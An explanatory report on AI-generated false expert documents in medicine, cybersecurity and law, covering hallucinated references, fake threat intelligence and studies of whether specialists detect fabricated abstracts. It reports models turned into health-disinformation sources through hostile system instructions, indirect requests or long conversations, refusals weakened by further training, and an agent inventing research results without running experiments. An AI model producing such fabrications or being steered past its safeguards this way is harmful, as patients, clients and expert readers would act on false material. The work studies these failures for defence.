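# AI-generated disinformation in professional fields: medicine, cybersecurity and law

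## What counts as disinformation in a professional field?

AI-generated disinformation in professional fields is false material that someone produces with AI and presents to specialists as expert work in order to deceive them. It may take the form of a clinical study, a report on a cyberattack or a court brief. Most public discussion of AI disinformation concerns elections and social media, where the audience is the general public. Doctors, security analysts and lawyers, by contrast, are trained to judge what they read, and other people's health, data or legal rights depend on how they act on it.

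The subject also includes much false material that nobody intended to be deceptive. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes invent studies and court cases in response to ordinary requests for help, and professionals sometimes pass these on without checking them. Most recorded cases contain no evidence of intent to deceive, so the terms used to describe them need to distinguish fraud from carelessness.

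### One invented study, several names

Suppose a medical journal receives a review article about a blood-pressure drug. One paragraph describes a trial that never took place, in which the drug supposedly cut strokes by a third among 412 patients. The reference for the trial gives authors, a journal, a year and page numbers.

In one version of the story, the article's author is a doctor who asked a chatbot to summarise the evidence and believed its answer, which included the trial. The chatbot's output is a hallucination, meaning false output that a language model produces when its user did not ask for anything false. The doctor's article contains misinformation, which is false content, whatever the intent of the person passing it on.

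If the author instead works for the drug's manufacturer, knows that there was no trial, and told the chatbot to write one up, the identical paragraph is disinformation. Disinformation is false content made or spread with intent to deceive. An honest colleague who later repeats the paragraph spreads misinformation that began as disinformation. In every version of this example, the citation is a fabricated reference, meaning that the study, case or report it cites does not exist.

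On these definitions, disinformation is one kind of misinformation. *What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) uses the words in the same way, but the Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* report reserves "mis-information" for false content that people share without meaning harm, and "dis-information" for false content that they knowingly share to cause harm. Requiring intent to harm suits hostile propaganda better than professional fraud, because a researcher who invents a trial to win a promotion deceives the journal's editors but may wish patients no harm.

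Fallis would also drop the requirement that disinformation be false. He defines it as misleading information that has the function of misleading. His example is a television commercial that compared an insecticide with a rival brand on roaches bred to resist the rival's poison. Nothing it showed was literally untrue. A drug company can similarly mislead by testing its drug against too small a dose of a competitor's. This problem is serious but much older than language models, and looking up the sources will not expose it because the trial is real.

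These choices affect the numbers that researchers report. Zeng and Brennen (2023), in *Misinformation*, argue that without a comparable definition, the scale of the problem is hard to measure and easy to underestimate or exaggerate. Studies of references, for example, use different definitions. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, a 2023 study, uses "fabricated" for citations that could not be found in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, or on the open web. Cohen and Yagel (2026), in *Did you cite your sources?*, use "hallucinated" for references that are fabricated, inaccurate or incomplete. A reference to a real paper with the wrong year would count under the second definition but probably not under the first. An obscure but genuine report might not turn up in the search and be wrongly counted as fabricated.

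### Three separate questions

It is easy to confuse three questions about a suspicious document: whether the text is false, whether a machine wrote it, and whether someone meant to deceive. Answering one does not settle the other two, as some variations on the drug study show.

| What happened | False? | Machine-written? | Meant to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor misreads a table and reports the wrong result | Yes | No | No |
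| A chatbot drafts an accurate summary of a real trial | No | Yes | No |
| A sales representative makes up a benefit that the drug turns out to have | No | No | Yes |
| A chatbot invents a trial and a doctor believes it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A researcher invents a trial without any AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| A manufacturer has a chatbot write up a trial that never took place | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Philosophers have discussed cases with the same structure as the sales representative's. In Fallis's example, someone tries to mislead the police by telling them that a friend is hiding in a cemetery, not knowing that the friend really is there. Fallis counts the statement as a lie but not as disinformation, because it misleads nobody.

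Each question calls for different evidence. Truth detection means judging whether a text is correct, whoever wrote it, and usually requires checking outside sources such as a trial register, a database of judgments or the software that a report describes. Authorship detection means judging whether a person or a machine wrote the text. It is a poor substitute for checking the facts, because a researcher may use a chatbot to polish the English of a sound study, and a forger may write without one. Judging intent means establishing what a person knew and wanted, using evidence such as messages, payments and patterns of conduct. Fallis suggests looking for signs that someone benefits from other people being misled, and points out that the clues to a lie are likely to differ from the clues to ignorance, although a single invented citation could result from either.

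Researchers commonly describe how well a test works by its sensitivity and specificity, which Trevethan (2017) explains for medical screening in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*. Sensitivity is the share of target items the test catches, and specificity is the share of other items it leaves alone. A reader who accepts every document as genuine has a specificity of 100 percent and a sensitivity of zero, so one figure means little without the other.

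A detector with high sensitivity and specificity can still be wrong about most of the items it flags. A journal might receive 1,000 manuscripts, 20 of which contain invented data, and screen them with software that has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. The software would flag 18 of the 20 fraudulent manuscripts and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged manuscripts would be honest. Trevethan warns that people often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that really are targets. This share falls as the target becomes rarer.

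Calculating any of these figures requires what Trevethan calls a reference standard, an independent way of knowing the right answer. A thorough library search comes close to providing one for invented citations, but there is rarely one for intent without a confession or an investigation.

### What a language model is

Developers train language models on a very large body of text so that they can continue a passage in a likely way. The models can therefore imitate the style and format of any kind of document in that text, including journal abstracts, security bulletins and judgments, even when the content is wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title that sounded like a computer science dissertation, but none was correct. The models also gave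 three different years, and two named the wrong university.

Kalai and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how developers grade their models. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing is the better strategy, as it is for a student in a multiple-choice exam.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on texts from one field. The developer starts from the model's existing settings instead of random ones, and so needs much less new material. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small public model from OpenAI. Its original training text came from web pages and contained little detailed security writing, so they used security news, records of software flaws and reports about hacking groups. The extra training took less than a day.

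### How professional documents earn trust

Specialists cannot recheck everything they use. A cardiologist does not rerun the trials behind a prescription, and a security analyst does not take apart every malicious program that another analyst has described. They rely on indirect signs: whether a document has the expected format, whether it cites sources, what credentials its authors hold, and whether a gatekeeper has accepted it. A gatekeeper is a person or body that decides what enters a professional record, such as an editor, a judge or the team that sorts incoming security reports.

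Judging a text by signs such as format, citations, credentials and gatekeepers' approval works well as long as those signs are hard to produce without doing the work. Language models make format and citations easy to produce. *Comparison of reference management software with new artificial intelligence-based tools* describes invented references with plausible journal titles, years and formatting, which even subject experts struggle to spot by eye. Credentials and gatekeepers' approval are harder to fake, although gatekeepers often judge by the same surface signs as everyone else.

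**Medical papers.** A medical paper gains standing when a journal sends it to other researchers for peer review and then publishes it. Later papers and treatment guidelines may then cite it. Reviewers have traditionally assessed the importance of the question, the methods, the risk of bias and the quality of the writing. They largely neglected fraud until recently because they lacked awareness, tools and training, according to *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials*. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* traces the idea that peer review should catch fraud only to the late 1980s, when American scientific leaders facing scandals and pressure from Congress held up the system as a safeguard, though critics objected from the start.

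Researchers still disagree about how effective peer review is against fraud. *Scientist trust in medical research* calls it an effective way to decrease fraud, while *Addressing researcher fraud* calls it generally ineffective at detecting or deterring fraud. The second view seems stronger for wholly invented data. Reviewers normally see the manuscript but not the patients, and *Addressing researcher fraud* quotes an earlier review of fraud cases, which concluded that scientists do not look for signs of falsified data because they do not expect it from colleagues. Many papers also circulate as preprints before any review.

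In cybersecurity, threat intelligence means reports and data about attackers, their methods and software weaknesses, which organisations share so that defenders can act. Readers trust such a report largely because of where it appears. Widely used sources, according to Ranade and colleagues, include the news site Krebs on Security, the MITRE Corporation's public database of known software flaws, and a repository of technical reports by malware analysts. Some defensive systems collect this material automatically, so a text from a familiar source may affect them before anyone has read it.

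A court filing carries the authority of the lawyer who signs it. In American federal courts, the lawyer certifies by signing that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts, as Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires. The other side has a motive to look for mistakes before the judge rules, though an opponent without a lawyer may lack the means to find them.

### The 2021 warning

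Early concern about language models and disinformation had little to do with medicine, cybersecurity or law. In October 2020, OpenAI, Stanford University and others convened a workshop on GPT-3, then the largest publicly known model of its type. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021), participants worried about false or propagandistic essays, tweets and news stories, but disagreed about whether a model would produce them more cheaply than paid writers.

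In 2021, a group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County turned to disinformation aimed at expert readers. They had in mind a campaign Google had uncovered that January, in which government-backed actors used fake accounts and blog posts about software exploits to target security researchers. The group's technical paper on fake threat intelligence appeared in February, and in June three of the group's members wrote for a general audience in The Conversation, a website for articles by academics.

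In *Study shows AI-generated fake cybersecurity reports fool experts*, Ranade, Joshi and Finin contrast two kinds of target. False material for the general public is often meant to damage the reputation of a company or a public figure, while false material inside an expert community could lead to wrong medical advice for doctors and patients. They call all of it "misinformation", including material that an attacker would plant on purpose. Their samples included a false report about attacks on airlines and their real-time flight data, and an abstract of an invented study on the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines. An analyst who acted on the airline report might spend time on software flaws that do not exist while a real one went unfixed.

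The group had stronger evidence for its warning about cybersecurity than for its warning about medicine. Security professionals in its test accepted most of the fake threat reports as true, but the group did not test the medical abstract on doctors. Its claim about medicine was a reasonable extrapolation from cybersecurity. Janku, Xiao and Caris have since written in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence* that newer models make false threat intelligence easier than ever to produce, and that research on detecting it lags behind.

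The warning matters because specialists make decisions that affect other people. A false professional document may change an outcome by misleading just one reader with the authority to act on it, while political disinformation generally has to reach a great many people. A doctor on a guideline committee influences the treatment of patients who will never see the false study, a security analyst's decision about what to block or ignore affects everyone on the network, and a judge's ruling binds the parties whether or not they noticed the bad citation.

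The same institutions also give specialists more chances to catch a mistake than a social media user has. A guideline committee normally weighs several trials together, so one invented trial may change little. A litigant can appeal a ruling. These protections are weakest when people have to act quickly on little evidence. Ranade and colleagues point out that public health decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic drew on preprints that had not yet gone through rigorous review.

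## How does a language model produce a false expert document, and do safeguards prevent it?

A language model writes a false clinical study the same way it writes an accurate summary of a real one. During training, developers repeatedly adjust the model so that it assigns a higher probability to the words that actually come next in the training text. Medical papers follow strong conventions, and a model trained on enough of them will reproduce their section order, the confidence interval after each effect, and the punctuation of their reference lists. This process doesn't require the study to have taken place or the cited sources to exist.

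### Why fluent text can be false

Kalai and colleagues explain mathematically why a language model's fluent text can be false. They start with a simpler task than writing: classifying statements as valid or invalid, on a test where half are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can be used for this task by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test, provided that possible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and that the model's probabilities roughly match its training text. A model that cannot separate true statements from false ones on some subject will therefore write false ones, even if its training text contained no mistakes.

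Some kinds of fact are harder for a model to judge than others. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely get it wrong, but no pattern connects people to their birthdays. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. For arbitrary facts like this, the theory predicts that a model that has had only its initial training will hallucinate at least as often as the share of facts that its training text mentions exactly once. If one birthday in five appears only once, the model should get at least one in five wrong.

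The format of a reference follows rules, but no rule determines who wrote a particular paper or on which page it begins.

### How a false reference takes shape

Suppose a user asks for a trial showing that a blood-pressure drug prevents strokes. The model generates the reference one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the ones before it. It will likely start with a surname that often appears in papers on hypertension. The title will probably follow the standard wording for a randomised trial, the journal will be one that publishes such trials, and the year will fall after the drug came on the market. If the training text cited a real trial many times, the most likely piece at each step is usually correct, and so is the full reference. If it cited the trial once or not at all, the most likely pieces may come from several different papers, producing a reference with a real author,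 a real journal and a plausible year for a paper that does not exist.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 fabricated references in papers at the AI conference NeurIPS. One reference appears to credit Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher, with an article called "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2". The title fits Nanda's work, and he published several related works in the same year, but no such article exists. Inventions this plausible were the main fault in only 1 percent of the cases, and two of the references still had "Firstname Lastname" where the author should be.

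Other false references are distorted versions of real ones. Nature (2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a citation of his own work. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the citation named Nature as the journal, and its DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac suspected an AI hallucination.

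In the largest recent test on medical text, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models both invented and distorted references. The researchers removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. In 55.4 percent of about 24,500 responses, the title matched no paper in four large indexes. The rate was 35.3 percent for the five models released in 2026. The test was hard because 50 of the passages had originally carried a fabricated reference, and for some of them there may be no suitable paper to find.

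When the models named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and year were almost always right, but the list of authors was right only about half the time. Typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. One likely reason is that most texts name only a paper's first author, so the other names appear less often in the training text. Some identifiers were also wrong. For example, one model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

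Topaz and colleagues found that, for the 50 passages published with a fabricated reference, the models' answers bore little resemblance to the original fabrication. The models were not simply repeating false references already in circulation, so a list of known fakes would catch few new ones.

Other experimental results are consistent with the theory that models make the most errors on rarely mentioned facts. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, and every one invented more when asked for recent work than for foundational work. The overall rates ranged from 11.4 to 56.8 percent, though they are probably a little too high, because a second check of 75 references counted as hallucinated found that 8 were real. In an earlier medical experiment that Naser summarises, GPT-4o invented 6 percent of its references on major depression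 but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) shows that references can have the right form and still be false. The researchers asked four models for references, then repeated the request with a limit on the years of publication. At most 2.6 percent of the references were outside the limit, but the share that the researchers could match to a real paper fell from 38.1 to 11.9 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5 to 1.9 percent for GPT-4o. An editor who checked only that the references were recent and properly formatted would not have noticed the problem.

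Web search does not stop language models from producing incorrect citations. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete reference entries. Only 50.9 percent of the entries were correct in every field. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited older ones, which suggests that the models relied heavily on their training text even when they could have looked the answer up.

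Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent a source, because they retrieve real records and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it does not support.

### From fine-tuned models to research agents

In 2021, producing a convincing false document in a specialised field took some technical skill. The Maryland group, for example, had to fine-tune GPT-2. Later general-purpose models were trained on text from nearly every profession and could follow plain-language instructions, so their users no longer needed to train a model themselves.

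In *Artificial Intelligence Can Generate Fraudulent but Authentic-Looking Scientific Medical Articles*, Májovský, Černý and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to write up a neurosurgical trial that never happened. The invented trial tested deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, for depression that had resisted other treatments. The article took about an hour to produce and had 1,992 words, 17 references, tables and the data for a chart. A neurosurgeon operated ChatGPT but gave it only general hints and corrected nothing.

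Three specialists then reviewed the article. The neurosurgeon considered it technically proficient but short, and noticed that it lacked an ethics approval number and didn't mention trial registration. Eight of the 17 references were flawed: four did not exist, two were irrelevant to the point they were cited for, one was a duplicate and one had the wrong DOI. The psychiatrist pointed out that the article never defined treatment-resistant depression and neglected side effects. The number of patients who improved was also well above anything in the literature. The statistician approved of the choice of tests but found that one table gave different averages from the text.

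These reviewers belonged to the research team and knew the article was fake, so we cannot infer from their comments whether a journal would have accepted it. Májovský and colleagues thought it would need expert review and some improvement before submission. The experiment did show that someone with no data could produce a complete draft within an hour, and that most of the draft's faults were ones a careless human author might also make.

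*Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* (Menz, Modi and colleagues, 2024) describes how pharmacists and other researchers at Flinders University in Australia generated 102 blog articles containing disinformation about vaccines and vaping in 65 minutes. The articles totalled more than 17,000 words and included invented testimonials from patients and clinicians, along with scientific-looking references. Other tools made 20 images in under two minutes and, according to Medical Xpress' *Medical researchers show AI can easily generate large volumes of health-related disinformation* (2023), a fake video of a health professional in five minutes. The researchers had no special knowledge of how to get around safeguards.

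The articles averaged only about 170 words and addressed groups such as young parents and pregnant women. They were much easier to write than a trial report that would satisfy a cardiologist. They are evidence that such articles had become easy to produce in bulk, but they provide little evidence of whether specialists would have believed them.

By 2025, researchers were building agents, systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), an agent based on GPT-5 produced entire research papers about AI, including invented results and figures, without running any experiments. Reviewing software built from three other models accepted up to 82 percent of them, often after noting concerns about their integrity. No human reviewers took part, and the subject was computer science, so the figure does not transfer to medical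 journals. But an agent that draws its tables, figures and text from a single set of invented results can avoid contradictions like the one the statistician spotted in ChatGPT's article. Fabricated datasets and images are themselves a growing problem for medical journals.

Models also leave traces when they invent people. 404 Media's *The AI Ghosts Contaminating Academic Publishing* describes research from Samsung and the University of Warsaw on the names that models repeatedly generate for experts in a given field. Some of these invented experts are now listed as co-authors of hundreds of AI-generated papers, articles and books.

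### How well safeguards work

Developers try to prevent deliberate misuse by training models to refuse some requests, and most consumer platforms also screen prompts and answers. The large companies forbid fraud and deception in their usage policies and can close an account for violations, but a policy stops a false document only if the company notices it.

The Australian researchers have tested these defences repeatedly. *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion* (Modi, Menz and colleagues, 2025) examined five models through developer interfaces, which businesses use to build products on top of a model. The researchers set up each model as a health chatbot, told it to give false answers in a scientific tone, and asked it ten health questions, each twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2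 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 answers.

Much of the same team later audited six consumer platforms, between 27 and 30 November 2025, for *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026). They sent each platform 90 requests on six well-known false health claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. A third of the requests asked for disinformation directly, and the rest indirectly. The table shows how many requests produced a false claim presented as fact.

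| Platform and model | Direct requests (of 30) | Indirect requests (of 60) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 | 54 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 | 66 |

Testing safeguards with only direct requests can miss failures. Gemini did as well as ChatGPT and Claude on direct requests, but it complied with nearly every indirect one.

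Across all six platforms, 44 percent of requests succeeded, compared with 88 percent in the earlier study, but the studies differ too much to conclude that the risk halved. The later audit covered newer models and added Copilot. It also tested finished consumer products, where the company controls the standing instructions and can add filters, while the researchers in the earlier study had the control that a business customer has. In the earlier study, the chatbots answered ordinary health questions after being set up to mislead, whereas in the later one the user asked for the disinformation. We therefore cannot infer from ChatGPT's perfect score how GPT-5.1 would behave through a developer interface with hostile instructions.

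Results also change over time, sometimes for the worse. When researchers first ran the consumer test in 2023, ChatGPT and Google's chatbot produced disinformation in response to direct requests that their successors refused in 2025. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Copilot initially refused in the 2023 test but no longer did so twelve weeks later. In 2025, it complied with nearly half of the direct requests. Claude refused every request in both years, so strong safeguards against this kind of request are feasible.

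These audits used well-known falsehoods aimed at the general public. Developers know about the supposed link between vaccines and autism and can train a model to recognise it. An invented trial of an obscure drug is much harder to notice, and a model that refuses to write false claims about vaccines may well write up the invented trial.

In early 2026, Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, who founded the preprint repository arXiv, tested how 13 models responded to requests ranging from naive curiosity to outright academic fraud. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* reports that GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when each was made only once. In longer conversations, every model eventually helped with at least some requests, if only by supplying information that a fraudster could use. Claude models were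 the most resistant. Alemi's job at Anthropic is a reason for some caution about that ranking, especially since Anthropic's Claude Code designed and ran most of the experiment, though the Australian audits also put Claude at or near the top.

In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (November 2026), Yang, Tian and colleagues tested safeguards and checked references. They asked seven models to support false or doubtful medical claims and to cite two journal articles each time. The models complied in 300 of 350 tasks, 126 of them at the first request. The two DeepSeek models complied in 99 of 100. However, the tests date from February and March 2025. Some of the claims also had no clear right answer, such as that coffee is bad for the heart, so the total overstates how much of the output was plainly false.

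Yang and colleagues checked 600 references and found that 336 did not exist and another 51 were real but described incorrectly by the model. A forger can therefore get false references just as an honest doctor can, and anyone who looks them up has a good chance of exposing the fraud. This protection may not last, because a model or search tool that reliably finds real papers helps honest users but also lets a forger cite genuine research alongside an invented trial.

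### Downloadable models and innocent-looking requests

Some developers, including DeepSeek and Meta, publish their models for anyone to download. This lets hospitals run a model on their own computers without sending patient records to another company, and Yang and colleagues report that more than 820 Chinese hospitals had deployed DeepSeek by May 2025. But once a model runs on someone else's computer, the developer cannot screen requests, close accounts or withdraw a version that turns out to be unsafe. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but anyone who has downloaded it can weaken those refusals with further training. Better safeguards on ChatGPT or Claude do not affect copies of other models that people have already downloaded.

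The other limit, which applies to every model however strong its safeguards, is that a request to write up a trial's results looks the same whether or not the trial took place. A chatbot normally has no access to the patient records that would show whether the numbers are real. Researchers have legitimate reasons to ask for help with an abstract, a statistical analysis or simulated data for a class, so a chatbot that refused all such requests would be useless to the honest majority. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests this trade-off with 810 requests. Each scenario appears in an openly improper, a disguised and a legitimate version, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything.

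Refusing harmful requests also does not prevent hallucinations, because the user has not asked for anything false. The useful safeguard against hallucinations is for the model to decline when it has no reliable answer. Only two of the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested did this more than rarely. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to supply a reference in 52.1 percent of its responses, saying that it could not give reliable details, but 21.3 percent of the references it did supply were fabricated.

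## Can experts tell fabricated text from genuine text by reading it?

Specialists who only read a text are poor at telling whether a machine wrote it. Far fewer studies have tested whether specialists can recognize false text this way, but the results so far suggest that this is hard too.

Recognising AI writing and recognising false claims are different skills and need different experiments. To test the first, researchers can have a person and a language model describe the same real study, so that every version is true and only the writer differs. To test the second, they can have one model write all the texts and make half of them false. Recognising AI writing would not help in the second test, because the model wrote every text.

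### Recognising machine writing

*Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether urologists could tell who had written an abstract. The researchers took 15 recent urology papers, removed the titles, authors and journal names, and gave the text to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model was told to write an abstract of each paper using only the findings in the text. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, then read the 45 AI abstracts mixed with the 15 published ones and judged who had written each.

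The urologists answered "unsure" in 14 of their 480 judgments. In the rest, they correctly identified 49.3 percent of the AI-written abstracts and 62.4 percent of the human-written ones, so they mistook about half of the AI-written abstracts for human work.

The urologists recognised 56.8 percent of GPT-5.5's abstracts as AI-generated, 50.9 percent of Gemini's and 40.0 percent of Claude's. They judged Claude's abstracts to be human-written almost as often as the genuine ones. GPT-5.5's abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as those from any other source, and Hack and colleagues suggest that this may have made them seem mechanical.

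The urologists' confidence didn't predict their accuracy. When they rated their confidence four out of five, they were right half the time. They also agreed on which abstracts were suspect no more often than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa was −0.009, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Neither a reviewer's confidence nor a suspicion shared by two reviewers would have helped an editor much.

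With only eight reviewers, the finer comparisons are shaky. Leaving out one reviewer changed whether GPT-5.5 and Gemini differed significantly from the human abstracts, although the result for Claude held. Some of the human authors may have used AI, since their papers dated from 2025 and 2026. But Hack and colleagues summarise a very similar test in ear, nose and throat medicine, in which 20 clinicians had an overall accuracy of 44.7 percent and Claude's abstracts were again among the hardest to recognise.

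All 60 urology abstracts described real studies, so the experiment did not test whether urologists can spot false findings. A urologist who mistook one of Claude's abstracts for a colleague's would probably have come to no harm by believing its findings.

*The detectability paradox* (Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with medical reports in English and French. One AI model extracted the clinical facts from a human-written report, and another, Microsoft's Phi-4, wrote a new report from those facts. Nine readers, four certified physicians and five trainees, each judged 100 reports, half written by people and half by Phi-4. They were right 60 percent of the time. Software that the researchers trained for the task was right 98 percent of the time.

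The software had a large advantage because it had learned from nearly 1,500 labelled reports in each language, while the readers had no such practice. Its score shows that Phi-4's writing contained regular patterns that the readers missed, but not how well it would do on another model's reports, because all its training reports came from the same collection and Phi-4 was the only machine author. The distinction between human and machine text was also not entirely clear, since some of the "human" French reports were English transcripts that the researchers had translated with the program DeepL.

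Rouhizadeh and colleagues warn that as models write better, clinicians will lose the ability to check where a document came from, and hallucinations may spread as a result. The spread of hallucinations doesn't follow directly from that loss, because a doctor who knows that software drafted a discharge letter still has to find the wrong dose in it.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. Most found accuracy close to chance. For texts that readers normally use to judge an author's competence, such as personal statements, essays and manuscripts, average accuracy was 58 percent. Longer texts did not necessarily help. In one study, 20 experienced oral and maxillofacial surgeons judged manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54 percent of the time. In another, 21 security professionals scored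 57 percent on phishing material. There were exceptions, including two people who assessed applications to a physical therapy programme and recognised AI-written statements 97 and 99 percent of the time. With only two raters, it is hard to know whether they were unusually skilled or the statements were easy to identify.

Older results were also mixed. In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, researchers posted a preprint comparing its fake medical abstracts with 50 from leading journals. Their reviewers recognised 68 percent of ChatGPT's abstracts, often because the writing seemed vague or formulaic. Children's National Hospital's *Study finds difficulty distinguishing between human and AI-written abstracts* reports that in a later experiment with ChatGPT 3.5, 102 health professionals correctly identified the origin of abstracts only 43 percent of the time. Since accuracy varied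 this much even with early models, the drop from 68 percent to the urologists' 49.3 percent is weak evidence that experts' accuracy is steadily declining.

The reaction to the 2022 preprint also shows how easily a finding about authorship can turn into a claim about truth. Reviewers were asked to say which abstracts came from ChatGPT. In Scientific American's *Research Summaries Written by AI Fool Scientists*, Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, worried about a situation in which "the experts are not able to determine what's true or not". The worry was reasonable, but supporting it takes a test in which readers separate true claims from false ones.

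### Recognising false claims

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in which 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery, from four German hospitals, each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made deliberately false claims supported by plausible explanations. The physicians indicated whether they would act on what they had read.

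| | Would act on it | Would not act on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True abstracts | 31 | 9 | 40 |
| False abstracts | 23 | 17 | 40 |

The physicians would have acted on 77.5 percent of the true abstracts and 57.5 percent of the false ones. These figures reflect both how well they could tell true abstracts from false ones and how willing they were to act on any abstract. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, measures the two separately.

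Suppose that each abstract gives the reader an impression of how credible it is. True abstracts make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The reader acts on any abstract whose impression exceeds some threshold. The distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

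d′ = z(share of true abstracts acted on) − z(share of false abstracts acted on)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For the German physicians, z(0.775) is 0.76 and z(0.575) is 0.19. The difference, d′, is about 0.57. A reader who could not tell the two kinds apart would have a d′ of 0. A doctor with a d′ of 0.57 who saw one true and one false abstract side by side would pick the true one about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

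Signal detection theory measures the threshold separately, with a number called c, which is minus the average of the two z values. Here c is about −0.47, which indicates a bias towards acceptance because it is negative. With the same d′ and no bias, the physicians would have acted on about 24 of the true abstracts and 16 of the false ones. They would have made seven fewer mistakes about false abstracts and seven more about true ones, so their overall accuracy would have stayed at roughly 60 percent.

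Telling doctors to be more suspicious would therefore do little good on its own. Readers with a d′ of 0.57 who rejected 90 percent of the false abstracts would also reject about three-quarters of the true ones. A bias towards acceptance is also sensible in ordinary work, where deliberately false studies are much rarer than in an experiment where half the abstracts are false.

The estimate is uncertain. According to Yesil, the physicians were 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.85. The interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean the physicians could not tell the two apart. Ratings by the same doctor are also not independent, because a trusting doctor is likely to accept several abstracts and a well-informed one may get several right. The 80 ratings came from only 20 doctors, so calculations that treat them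 as 80 separate opinions can give a misleading margin of error.

Willingness to act is also an imperfect measure of belief, since a careful doctor might believe a true abstract and still want more evidence before changing a treatment. But the physicians also rated how accurate each abstract seemed, and the average scores were 3.15 for the true abstracts and 2.88 for the false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The security professionals in the Maryland group's 2021 experiment, who accepted most of the fake threat reports, also had trouble recognizing the genuine ones.

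### Why good writing misleads experts

The German physicians gave the true abstracts 3.23 for structure and the false ones 3.20, so structure was almost no help in telling them apart. Yet they gave significantly higher scores for structure, precision and apparent accuracy to the abstracts they would have acted on. Grammar made no difference, perhaps because GPT-5's grammar was good throughout.

Yesil concludes that the physicians based their decisions on how persuasive the abstracts were. The ratings are consistent with that explanation but can't prove it, because a doctor who had already decided to trust an abstract might then have rated it higher on everything. An experiment that presented the same claim in well-written and badly written versions would be more informative.

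In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated answers to real clinical dilemmas, some from AI tools and some from people. The physicians' satisfaction with the answers did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited.

Language models can produce precise, well-organised text as easily as correctly formatted text, so these qualities no longer help readers separate true claims from false ones. A reader who still takes them as evidence of competence will be reassured without good reason.

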